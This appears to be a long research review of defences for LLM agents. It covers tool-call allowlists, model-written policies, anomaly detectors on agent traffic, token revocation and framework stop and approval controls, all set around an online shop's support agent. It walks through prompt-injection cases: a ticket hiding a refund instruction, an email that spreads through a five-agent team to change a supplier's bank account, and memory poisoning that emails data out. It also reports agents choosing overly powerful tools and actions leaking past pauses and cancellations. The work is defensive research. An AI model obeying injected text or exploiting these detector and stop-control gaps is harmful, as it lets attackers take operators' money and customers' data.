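Alhindi's attacks succeeded 7% of the time when they relied on a misled model and 27% when a script had full control, because a misled model often fails to make every call an attack needs. The limits were also close to ideal because they were copied from an answer key listing the necessary functions. A real operator has no such key and would probably grant more. The drop in completed tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.27), but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss of ten percentage points.

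The vault kept its key out of every place the probes looked, including the agent's files and its requests to other websites, and an authenticated request to GitHub worked. The connector for FRED, an economic data service, failed because FRED expects the key in the web address and the vault put it in a request header. The key didn't leak, but the agent couldn't get its data. The test covered only two connectors and 16 hand-picked probes, so it checks whether the product works as described but can't estimate how often it would fail.

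Only Kodathala measured delay. The access decision took 0.03 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the 1.1 to 12.5 seconds that the models took to respond. A gateway on another machine would also add a network trip, which this figure excludes. Progent probably adds much more delay, because it calls a model to write and update its policies.

All four teams tested systems they had built themselves. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks designed to target Progent, which raised the attack success rate only slightly, but an independent team with time to study the defence might find more effective attacks.

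### Harm through permitted calls

In both versions of Alhindi's test, the successful attacks used only functions needed for the user's task. With the misled model, about half of them used the function for sending money, which the agent had been given to pay a bill but used to pay the attacker.

A hijacked support agent at the shop could likewise issue one $49 refund after another, each passing the rule on amounts. The cap of 200 calls an hour would limit the loss to $9,800 an hour, and the refund budget would lower that to $588 an hour. Over an eight-hour night, the shop would still lose about $4,700, and honest customers would get no refunds because the attacker had used up the budget.

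The shop can narrow the endpoint further by allowing only one refund per order, capping it at what the customer paid, and sending the money only to the card used for the purchase. An attacker would then need real orders to profit, but could still get the money back while keeping the goods, because the policy engine can't check whether the headset was broken.

Some systems also track where each argument came from, so they can refuse a payment if the recipient came from an email. Alhindi suggests adding such rules on top of function limits. They would stop many of the payments in the benchmark, but they suit the shop less because its agent is supposed to act on what strangers write in tickets.

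Human review is another option. In Zhu and colleagues' protocol, a request to change something creates a draft by default, and a person approves it before it takes effect. The shop's 40 agents issue about 480 refunds an hour. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take eight people, so the shop would probably review only refunds above a set amount, and an attacker could keep each refund below it.

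Splitting the work among several agents doesn't remove the problem either. Alhindi built an accounts team of five agents in which the one that read suppliers' email had no access to the bank. A malicious email told any AI assistant to change a supplier's bank details. The agents passed the instruction along, and in 23 of 40 runs it reached the coordinator, which could edit the list of payees. The coordinator changed the account in 7 of those runs. No payment went to the attacker during the test, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the wrong account.

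Each agent had stayed within its permissions, but the way text moved between them created a risk. Alhindi had predicted the route by analyzing the whole team's permissions. After the agent that read email was replaced with an ordinary program that extracted four fields from each invoice, the note reached no agent in 40 runs. Support tickets are harder to treat this way because the agent needs the customer's own account of what went wrong.

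### Writing the policy and keeping it current

Somebody has to decide which calls a job needs, and people seem able to agree on this when the job is narrow. In *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark of agents that call more tools than a request requires, two trained annotators marked the smallest sufficient set of tools for each of 240 requests. Their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They followed a written policy and chose from 48 clearly defined tools, which is more help than most operators have.

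Building an allowlist from an agent's past calls is quicker but riskier, because agents often use more access than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that most of the eleven models tested sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and did so much more often after a tool had failed. An allowlist based on the log would keep those unnecessary tools available. An agent may also treat a refused call as a tool failure, so the operator should expect it to ask for broader access afterwards.

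Several parties usually set the rules. A company may forbid certain transfers, a developer may restrict sensitive tools, and a user may want to protect a folder. Progent arranges these rules in layers, and a lower layer can tighten the rules above it but not loosen them. Benkovich and Valkov keep each agent's definition in files, so colleagues can review a change before it takes effect and roll it back afterwards. Review matters because an overly broad policy causes no errors. The shop would find out within hours if its agent couldn't read tickets, but it might never notice that the agent could also delete them.

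Rules can be enforced predictably and still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), another system for checking agents' tool calls, recommends testing a policy much as programmers test code, by checking that the tests trigger every rule, deliberately introducing small errors to see whether the tests catch them, and using scenarios written by someone else.

Policies also go out of date as tools change. If the refund system switches from cents to dollars, a limit of 5,000 that used to mean $50 now means $5,000. A switch from dollars to cents is safer, but it would turn a $50 limit into 50 cents and block ordinary refunds. A new optional argument, such as a different card to receive the money, is dangerous if the policy ignores arguments it doesn't mention. Lodderstedt and colleagues require the token issuer to refuse requests with unknown fields. The gateway can do the same, and it can also stop and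 request a review when a tool no longer matches its pinned description. None of the four test set-ups changed its tools midway, so the results don't show how quickly a good policy goes out of date.

Having a model write the policy saves work, and *Progent* has the best evidence on how well this works. The model first writes a policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have tampered with. Keeping that first policy unchanged cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. With policy updates, all approved automatically, the rate was 1.0%.

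Updates are riskier because the model writes them after seeing outside text. A separate program therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed one P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Lowering the refund limit from $50 to $30 passes this test. Adding the customer export doesn't, and needs approval. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval, few enough for a person to read properly. The comparison works because Progent's rules have a fixed logical form. Nothing similar exists for the detailed OAuth permissions in *RFC 9396*, whose fields mean different things in different APIs.

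No attack succeeded when an idealised human reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion. This reviewer would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients or add a malicious address to the approved list. A reviewer tired of approval requests would do worse, though the 1.0% figure suggests that the damage would be limited. Results also depended on which model wrote the policy, but the attack success rate stayed below 5% with every model that Shi and colleagues tried.

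Hand-written rules did better on ASB, reducing the attack success rate to zero, compared with 3.9% for generated rules. Most of the generated rules' failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. A person who already knows which tools to trust has an advantage in telling them apart.

Progent also assumes that the user's request is honest. That is reasonable for an employee's own assistant, but the support agent takes requests from customers, any of whom could be an attacker. If a model wrote a new policy for each ticket, an attacker would be able to influence the policy through the ticket's text. The shop is better off keeping its half page of fixed rules and using a model, at most, to tighten them for a particular ticket.

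## Controlled tests of anomaly detection on agent traffic

The attacks that got past endpoint limits used only calls the agent was allowed to make, so detectors have to find signs of an attack within permitted calls. In tests, detectors that read the contents of calls have done this far better than detectors that track only which tools the agent used. But the tests include few harmless sessions, and none demonstrates a false positive rate low enough for a firm where one session in 10,000 is an attack.

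Few of the detectors use only a baseline of normal behaviour. Most are trained on sessions labelled as harmless or attacked, or prompt a language model to classify the activity.

### Metadata against content

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, a study by Sultan Zavrak of Düzce University, compares the two kinds of evidence directly. The detector turns each session into a graph whose nodes are tool calls. One kind of edge joins each call to the next, and another joins two calls when text from the first call's response appears in the second call's arguments. For the online shop's support agent, the calls for the ticket, the customer record and the refund would be three nodes in a row, with an extra edge from the ticket to the refund because both contain the order number.

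Zavrak described the nodes in two ways. The metadata version contained the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments, which is a number that usually changes when the arguments change but doesn't reveal their content. For the content version, a small language model turned the arguments and the response into 384 numbers each, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers.

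The main data set, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks changed call arguments, tool responses or, in 82% of cases, both. A second data set, ATBench, has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions, most of them very short.

The metadata detector reached an AUROC of 0.64 when trained on some RAS-Eval tasks and tested on others. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the text of the calls included, every type of neural network Zavrak tried reached at least 0.89. The best method, an ensemble of decision trees, reached 0.975 without using the graph of how calls were connected. A neural network without the graph also did nearly as well as the best one with it, so the useful evidence was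 in the text rather than the connections.

A gateway that logs only endpoints and sizes records roughly the same information the metadata detector had. A detector using those logs would rank an attacked session above a harmless one 64% of the time, which is too close to the 50% expected by chance to justify paging on-call staff.

Metadata can still reveal other kinds of misuse. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly don't change which tools the agent calls, and the metadata detector did not receive the timing or number of calls, the two figures most likely to expose a bulk theft of customer records.

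Content did not guarantee detection either. One of the graph detectors caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% that changed arguments alone. The best AUROC on ATBench was 0.78.

The content results may also be too high because a single model, glm-4-flash, produced all the attacked sessions, while eight models produced the harmless ones. A detector that recognised glm-4-flash's style would therefore appear to detect attacks. To test whether metadata could identify the model, Zavrak trained a classifier to pick out glm-4-flash among the harmless sessions. It scored 0.41, worse than guessing. Zavrak did not run this check on content, where style is more likely to show, and RAS-Eval has too few harmless glm-4-flash sessions to test detection on that model alone. The metadata score of 0.64 is probably fair, but part of the gap between it and the content score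 of 0.975 could come from style.

### Detectors that memorise the test

Researchers often split sessions at random into a training set and a test set. If sessions from the same task end up in both, a detector can identify the task from the tools used and apply the labels it learned for that task in training. Zavrak measured the effect by training the same model on splits with and without this overlap.

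| What the detector saw | AUROC on unseen tasks | AUROC with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The 0.898 score from a random split overstates how useful metadata is for detecting anomalies, because the detector would be close to useless once an agent started a new kind of job. Mixing data sources can also inflate scores. When Zavrak pooled the two data sets and added harmless sessions from a third, the AUROC of one detector rose from 0.92 to 0.97, perhaps because it could partly distinguish sessions by source.

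Other researchers have started to guard against this. The benchmark in *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) uses different MCP servers for training and testing, and keeps three types of attack and 17 categories of server out of training. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines a related fault, in which a reproducible test still reports an outcome partly defined by the researchers' own label for the attack.

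### Harmless sessions with the same steps

In memory poisoning, an agent stores a malicious instruction from a document in its long-term memory, then recalls it in a later session and emails data to the attacker. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, trained a detector on 19 features of the tool log, such as how often the agent read its memory and whether it did so before sending an email. The detector saw neither the text of messages nor their recipients. It caught 98% of successful attacks, with an AUROC of 0.99, but the order of the agent's calls looked like weaker evidence when Leong tried the detector on ordinary office work.

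However, all 2,520 sessions in that test came from poisoned agents, so the detector had learned only to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The sessions also contained just 22 distinct combinations of features, and a lookup table of those combinations did as well as the detector. On combinations missing from the training data, accuracy fell to the level of always guessing the more common answer.

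Leong then ran a preregistered follow-up, with the design and predictions fixed before data collection. Thirteen models did harmless tasks in 4,160 main sessions, and a fourteenth model added 200 more. A typical task was to look up a project deadline in memory and email it to the team. The detector flagged 25% of the main sessions in which reading the memory was optional and 58% of those in which it was mandatory. Across all 4,360 sessions, it flagged all 1,713 in which the agent read its memory before emailing, and none of the others.

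The attack requires those two steps in that order, but so does checking a deadline and then telling a colleague about it, which an assistant might do. If one session in 100 were an attack, even the lower false positive rate would produce about 25 false alarms for each real one. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter.

Checking recipients distinguished the attacks, which sent email outside the company, from the harmless sessions only because Leong had designed the harmless tasks to involve no outside email. In a further test, agents had good reasons to write to clients, suppliers and auditors. A rule that required both a memory read and an outside recipient still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails (45%).

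False alarms also varied with the model and its tools. Some models usually checked their memory before emailing and set off the detector in 76% to 100% of harmless sessions, while others never did. GPT-4.1 never did when it had to look up each fact by its exact name, but with a search tool it searched its memory before emailing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. A firm that changes one tool may therefore need a new baseline, even if the model and the job stay the same. The firm also has to log memory reads, since some agent software performs them without a tool call.

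Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, had the same difficulty finding unauthorised agents on company computers. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connecting to a non-AI service. In their test, two rules based only on a program's processes and connections flagged every twin, while their own detector, which also checked which service the program contacted, flagged none. The test was small, with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads on one computer, and it concerned detecting agents rather than attacks.

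### A detector that reads the whole session

Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Uber, collect as much content as they can. Their system, ADR, has a sensor on employees' laptops that reads the session files of coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code. It recovers the user's prompt, the model's reasoning, and every MCP tool call and its result. They chose this over a gateway, which receives the calls but not the user request that led to them. They suggest that a gateway could do more if each MCP call carried the original prompt and the agent's reasoning.

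Detection has two stages. GPT-4o first screens each session and clears only the plainly harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4 then investigates the rest and can look up the source code of the tools involved, notes on known attacks, and company policy. If a user asked for a ticket summary, but the agent read the computer's login keys and sent a web request, the prompt would show that the task required neither action.

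ADR's developers tested it on a benchmark they built, which has 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks. They also ran ADR on AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection benchmark, and compared it with three other detectors. ALRPHFS matches an agent's behaviour against 301 known attack patterns and asks a language model about unclear cases. GuardAgent checks actions against 47 security policies, and LlamaFirewall is Meta's general guardrail for agents.

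| Detector | Attacks caught, Uber's benchmark (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | Attacks caught, AgentDojo (of 38) | False alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR's lead is much larger on the benchmark its developers built than on AgentDojo, where ALRPHFS raised no more false alarms than ADR and missed six attacks. The notes ADR consults are organised by the same 17 attack techniques the developers used to build their own benchmark, which may have helped it. But without the notes, ADR still caught 59% of the attacks, well ahead of the other systems. Removing access to the tools' source code reduced its performance slightly more than removing the notes did, and removing company policy made almost no difference.

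ADR did worst on attacks that abused permissions, a category that includes exploiting a tool's excessive access and impersonating another agent. It caught only one of the five. This result matters most for valid-credential misuse because these attacks are the closest in the benchmark to what a thief with the support agent's token would do, but five cases are too few to estimate a rate.

On its own benchmark, ADR cost an average of $0.024 and took an average of 18.5 seconds per task. At 10,000 sessions a day, the cost comes to $240 a day. The first stage settled 41% of tasks in 2.3 seconds each, and the rest took about 30 seconds each. Sending every task straight to the second stage raised the share of attacks caught from 67% to about 80%, but it produced two false alarms and increased the average cost to $0.031 and the average time to 28 seconds.

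### What zero false alarms in 260 tasks can prove

As noted earlier, a detector that flags none of 260 harmless tasks could still have a true false positive rate of just over 1%. If that rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance that all 260 pass is (1 − p)^260, and setting this equal to 5% gives the bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/260) ≈ 1.15%

That is 115 false alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions. With one attack in 10,000 sessions, ADR's precision could be anywhere from 0.6% to 100%.

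The calculation assumes that a firm's sessions resemble the benchmark's. GPT-4 wrote some of the harmless tasks as variations on existing ones, so they may be less varied than real work. On AgentDojo, ADR flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks, or 5.5%. Analysts at Uber have also found false alarms among ADR's alerts, so its true false-alarm rate there isn't zero.

Small tests are therefore much more useful for rejecting a detector than for approving one. A false positive rate of 25% on simple office tasks was enough to reject Leong's detector, but no result on 260 tasks could show that ADR raises few enough false alarms for a firm with 10,000 sessions a day.

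### The same system with different settings

A false positive rate also depends on the detector's configuration. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) measured one system under two settings. The system checks each action before the agent can carry it out, first with fixed rules, then with a list of suspicious patterns alongside a trained classifier, then with a separate language model and, in unclear cases, a person. Fokou sent 280 harmful actions and 50 harmless ones directly to the system, as if an attacker had full control of the agent.

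By default, the classifier skips seven kinds of action, including writing files and sending email, and the language model checks them instead. With that setting, the system blocked 277 of the 280 harmful actions and none of the 50 harmless ones. When the classifier checked every action, the system blocked all 280 harmful actions, but also 18 harmless ones (36%).

The classifier caused 14 of those false alarms, each with a confidence of 1.00. It was 98.8% accurate on its own test data, but that data tested whether text was a prompt injection, not whether an agent's action was harmful. The language model caused the other four. Those actions go through the same steps under either setting, but the model's decisions may vary between runs, so the default setting's lack of false alarms may be partly luck. Zero false alarms in 50 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%.

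Fokou had also added blocking rules and 17 new patterns after seeing which attacks got through. That is a sensible way to build a security policy, but the reported 277 and 280 come from the version adjusted to the test.

Unbalanced training data can do even more damage. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model on about 81,000 examples, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The model then classified 30 logs of agents' work as benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 10 of the 15 benign logs malicious, a false positive rate of 66.7%. With so few logs, the true rate could lie between about 42% and 85%.

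That figure understates the problem, because the model didn't label any of the 30 logs benign. It labelled the other 5 harmless logs suspicious, along with 6 of the 15 attacks, so a firm that treated "suspicious" as an alarm would have received an alarm for every log. In one harmless log, an agent queried a database, turned the result into a PDF and emailed the report, which the model mistook for data theft. The model had answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice security questions correctly, but it had seen too little ordinary work to recognise it. Rewording the model's instructions didn't fix this.

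### Staged attacks and real ones

Attacks are far more common in these tests than in any working firm. The table gives each false positive rate per 10,000 harmless cases, where a case is a session, task, action or log, depending on the test.

| Test | Share of cases that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms per 10,000 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval, decision trees on content | 86% | 93% | 710 |
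| Li and colleagues, own benchmark | 14% | 67% | 0, but possibly up to 115 |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo | 41% | 100% | 545 |
| Fokou, default setting | 85% | 99% | 0, but possibly up to 582 |
| Fokou, classifier on everything | 85% | 100% | 3,600 |
| Del Rosario | 50% | 60% | 6,667 |

Tests in which attacks are common make a detector's alerts look more reliable than they would be in use. On AgentDojo, 38 of ADR's 41 alerts were correct, a precision of 93%. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, the same detector's precision would be about 0.2%. A test with 42 attacks at that realistic rate would need 420,000 sessions, so researchers have a practical reason to make attacks common.

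Firms that want to train their own detector have plenty of harmless sessions but hardly any attacks. When Zavrak cut the labelled sessions to a tenth, the AUROC of one content detector on RAS-Eval fell from 0.94 to 0.80. Training it first on harmless sessions alone, which any firm could do, lowered the AUROC further, to 0.69.

The attackers in these tests are also mostly fixed scripts, whereas a real attacker can notice that an attempt has failed and try something else. Li and colleagues search automatically for new attack variants before deployment and add what they find to ADR's notes, but their benchmark figures don't show how ADR would do against someone who had studied it. Leong made 1,016 attempts with adapted attacks, but none succeeded, so they couldn't test the detector. The detection rates in the table are therefore best read as rates against attackers who don't know the detector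 is there.

### The time and privacy costs of reading content

The detectors that read content mostly produce their results after the harm has occurred. Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so it is useful for audits and investigations but not for stopping a refund. ADR's sensor collects sessions only once an hour, so the 18.5 seconds of analysis add little to the delay.

Fokou's system decides before each action, and the delay depends on which check produces the decision. Fixed rules took less than a millisecond, the classifier typically 1.9 seconds and the language model 2.1 seconds. Fokou expects better software to bring the classifier below 50 milliseconds. Until then, a support ticket with three calls would take about six seconds longer if each call went through the classifier. The shop could use the slow check only for refunds and review reads of tickets and customer records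 afterwards.

Content detection also involves handling customers' addresses, orders and complaints. The gateway already processes most of this data, because it has to read the amount of a refund to enforce the $50 limit. The detector also stores the data, and often sends the text to a second company's model. Uber's system removes passwords and similar secrets from stored sessions where possible, keeps the records for 13 months and gives only security staff access. Legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before deployment.

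Zavrak concedes that organisations that can't inspect content may have to rely on metadata, even at an AUROC of 0.64. *ANT* (2026) provides a data set for this situation. It labels agents' network traffic with the overall task and each stage of the work, so researchers can measure how much they can learn from encrypted traffic without reading the messages.

A compromise may be possible, because Zavrak's best detector worked on numbers computed from each call rather than on the text itself. The shop's gateway could compute those numbers as calls pass through and then discard the text. It would hold much less customer data in readable form, but anyone investigating an alarm would have no ticket to read.

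## Controlled tests of revocation and stop controls

After an alarm, the security team revokes the agent's token or presses a stop button, and the software reports success. Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested whether the agent's actions end at that point. In all three, some actions still took effect after a control had apparently worked. The researchers set up the conditions for these failures, so the results show how isolation can fail but give little evidence of how often it does.

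### Six stages from the order to its effect

In a firm with several gateways, each may keep its own copy of the agent's permissions, so a revocation has to reach them all. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Lifei Liu, Haoran Yu and Danping Zhang divide the path of a revocation into six stages. A "receiver" here is a server that forwards incoming revocation messages to a group of gateways.

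| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a signed message about it |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the message and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

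For a listed set of gateways and a set period, the revocation is complete only if

C0 and, for every gateway, C4 and C5

all hold. The stages in between are signs of progress. Evidence for C5 has to come from the systems the agent acts on, such as the shop's refund records, because a gateway's own log can't confirm what happened behind it.

The paper proves that nobody can judge completion from stages C0 to C3 alone. For example, the shop's records could be identical up to C3 on two nights. On Monday every gateway installs the block, but on Tuesday a network fault separates one gateway from its receiver, and that gateway allows one more refund. A monitor that sees only the first four stages has the same input on both nights, so it must give the same answer. If it reports "complete", it is wrong on Tuesday, and if it doesn't, it can never confirm a success like Monday's. The monitor needs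 evidence from the gateways and the refund records, or a stronger guarantee, such as gateways that refuse every call when they lose contact.

The optional completion message in Parecki's draft standard doesn't fill this gap, since it covers only the issuer's side.

### A message that arrived but went no further

To test this, Liu, Yu and Zhang set up 16 servers in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server, sent revocation messages to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The gateways sat in front of a file server and a database. The researchers took the identities of 225 calls from runs of a public agent benchmark and turned each into a harmless, reversible action that created one file or one database row. They could count the actions that were actually carried out by inspecting the files and rows.

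The fault was a network rule on one receiver's machine that blocked only the receiver's traffic to its gateways. Messages from Keycloak still reached that receiver, and the agent's calls still reached the gateways and the systems behind them. In every round, the receiver returned the usual success code and stored the revocation, but its four gateways never received it.

| Condition | Calls that took effect, of 225 |
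|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 0 |
| One receiver cut off from its gateways | 112 |
| After the researchers removed the fault | 0 |

The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of servers. This consistency isn't statistical evidence, because the design fixed the result in advance by assigning 112 of the 225 calls to the isolated gateways. The test does establish that the fault caused the failure, which appeared with the fault, disappeared without it, and stayed within the four gateways behind it. The failure also appeared in a smaller test on one machine with different policy software.

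Polling wouldn't have fixed this failure, because Keycloak had already recorded the pushed message as delivered, which left no message for the receiver to fetch. The fix has to start from the missing gateway receipts, or from a separate record of revocations that the gateways can read.

Extra repair paths also require more messages. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with a fifth of the delivery paths blocked, polling a log let through about 51 calls per gateway after revocation, while pushed messages with an independent repair path let through fewer than one. The repair used eight messages per gateway instead of six. With half the paths blocked, it still worked well but needed 9.5 messages, over the preset limit of 8.1, and was reported as a failure.

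They also ran a live agent on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly small model. The agent attempted ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. They revoked the agent's session after its first tool call, then let it continue.

| | Revocation reached the gateway | Revocation stopped at the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Calls after revocation | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or data | 0 | 145 |

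The agent made far fewer calls in the normal condition because it soon gave up when the gateway refused it, so the two columns don't compare equal numbers of attempts. Of the 60 runs, some of which had no revocation, only 4 passed the benchmark's check, so most of the 145 changes came from an agent that was failing at its task.

The researchers induced the fault, and the study doesn't estimate how often a receiver loses contact with its gateways in normal operation. They used an experimental Keycloak feature in one cloud region and wrote the software that connected it to the gateways.

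Gateway receipts are better evidence of a completed revocation than message delivery, but they are still not enough. The researchers applied three rules to eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating a stored message as completion gave seven false reports of completion. Requiring a receipt from every gateway still gave five, including three in cases where an agent's call had got through. The full rule gave none, but the researchers wrote both the rule and the test cases. Their monitor keeps reporting a violation after a late receipt arrives, because the receipt can't undo a refund that the gateway had already allowed.

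The monitor took about 7 milliseconds to assess 1,024 gateways, but 3.8 seconds to store all their receipts one by one. Storing the receipts delays the all-clear but doesn't delay the block.

### A pause that stops only one branch

A team may also try to stop an agent through its framework, the software library used to build it. Frameworks commonly offer a pause for human approval, a way to cancel a run, or a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The basic tests used small scripted programs instead of a language model, so each gave a repeatable yes-or-no result.

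Khan tested the frameworks against four rules. No action that needs approval may happen between the pause and the decision. A rejected action may never happen. An action may happen only once, even if the run stops and resumes. Once the framework has reported that a run is cancelled or out of time, no further action from that run may take effect. The frameworks have no formal guarantee of these rules. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and their documentation, and leaves it to the developers to decide whether each failure is a bug.

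The most serious failure occurs when a framework runs independent branches of a workflow in parallel, as many do. When one branch needs approval, the framework suspends it but lets the others finish the current step. If one of those branches issues a refund, the money goes out before the framework gives anyone a chance to reject it.

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find which actions an approval pause stops. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval, but on another branch, went ahead during the pause. The 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did not, nor did the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. A LangGraph programmer who knows that the pause doesn't cover the whole run can therefore avoid much of the danger by putting the approval directly before the action it guards, with nothing irreversible running alongside.

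| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Approval | A parallel action went ahead in all five frameworks that ask before acting. CrewAI asks for review only afterwards |
| Resuming after approval | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action that had preceded the pause. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's did not |
| Cancellation | In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the cancellation. In JavaScript, ordinary asynchronous code did so too |
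| Time limit | Both versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework let an action finish after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action was done |

Khan had to use an external time limit for LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework because the tested releases had none of their own. OpenAI's framework sensibly rejects time limits on tools it cannot interrupt.

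Firms sometimes move long-running work to an engine such as Temporal, which records each completed step so that a restart doesn't repeat it. In Khan's tests, Temporal prevented the repeated action but not the parallel one. Actions also went ahead after a timeout or a cancellation unless the tool regularly checked whether someone had cancelled it. This matches Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative.

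### How often a model sets off the leak

The parallel leak does harm only if a sensitive action runs alongside a pause. When a language model is in charge, this usually happens because the model issues several tool calls in one turn. Khan wrote ten tasks to measure how often models do this and ran each 100 times. GPT-4o combined a sensitive call with a harmless lookup in 14% of the runs in which it made the sensitive call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

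Khan then ran three tasks, chosen to trigger the leak, through LangGraph using four models and 300 runs per model. The action took effect during the pause in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek, a total of 215 leaks in 1,200 runs (18%).

The action leaked every time a model proposed the combination, but Khan had put the approval and the action on parallel branches of the workflow. The 100% leak rate therefore confirms the mechanism found earlier. The models' rate of proposing the combination varied, on tasks chosen to produce it.

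Results were less concerning on τ-bench, a public benchmark of ordinary customer-service tasks that simulates an online shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 turns containing a sensitive call, and none of those turns also contained a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. However, GPT-4o put two or more changes into 9 of its 52 turns containing a sensitive call, while Claude never put more than one into a turn.

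This caution seems to depend on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that plainly called for two actions, such as releasing new software and telling the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Jobs that need several changes aren't rare. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks need at least two. Several of the models are now old, and a framework that relies on a model's usual behavior may work differently after the next update.

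An attacker can also induce this combination of calls. Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models, 100 times each. GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside ordinary lookups 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash never. In all 121 cases, the refund went out during the approval pause.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 incidents that directly involved a failed stop control. Six concerned actions repeated after a resume, five concerned approval pauses in parallel branches, and two concerned cancellations. The five reports on parallel pauses describe a related fault, in which the framework mishandles several approval requests at once, but none describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding. Users may not notice an action that ran despite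 a stop control, and most of the reports come from LangGraph's large tracker, so 13 is a minimum and can't be turned into a rate.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy, called SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must consult before it happens. It checks whether:

1. someone has cancelled the run, in which case it refuses;
2. it has already released the same action, in which case it refuses the repeat;
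3. a person has rejected the action, in which case it refuses again;
4. the action needs approval, in which case it holds the action until a decision arrives.

Anything else goes ahead. The framework may still run its branches in an awkward order, but during a pause a parallel branch can only submit a request and can't complete the refund.

To recognise repeats, the gate needs a stable name for each action, such as "refund for order 1234". If the programmer generates a new name for every attempt, the gate treats a repeated refund as a new one. If two different refunds share a name, the gate refuses the second, which is annoying but safer.

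When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the action routed through the gate, none leaked, and neither did any of the 400 runs with the poisoned ticket. The gate holds a refund for approval regardless of who initiated it. It doesn't detect prompt injection, so an attacker's refund will still go through if a reviewer approves it.

The gate added little delay. In 20 simulated shop conversations, it released all 20 legitimate changes, taking a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change. A script approved the changes immediately, so this excludes the time a person would need. If the gate saves each decision to disk before replying, so that a restart doesn't erase a cancellation, a typical reply takes about 7 to 11 milliseconds.

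All of this depends on complete mediation, because a tool that the programmer forgot to connect to the gate can still act during a pause. Khan therefore also ran the tools in an environment where the operating system blocked every network connection except the one to the gate. The unconnected tool then failed with an error, which a programmer is likely to notice, instead of silently sending money. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions, because another program might act on what the tool writes there.

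The gate can't recall an action it has released, and actions have to wait when it is down. Khan's testing during development found two mistakes in the gate, including one that could have released the same held action twice. Khan fixed both. However, Khan designed both the gate and the tests, so an independent team might find others.

### Authority that outlives the token

Even a perfect gate in front of the agent doesn't stop work that has already moved elsewhere, such as queued jobs and tasks running on credentials the agent obtained with its token. Zhu and Wang also include reservations. For example, money set aside for a payment may go out without another check of the token.

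*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) argues that a service must check an agent's authority again when it makes a change permanent. That authority may have been revoked since the agent last checked its permissions, so even an honest agent can have outdated information about what it is allowed to do.

Cutting off everything the hijacked agent has delegated work to would be too broad. Suppose a warehouse agent prints return labels for both a hijacked support agent and the staff at the returns desk. Shutting down the warehouse agent would leave the returns desk without labels, but leaving it running would let it finish the hijacked agent's jobs, mixed in with its legitimate ones.

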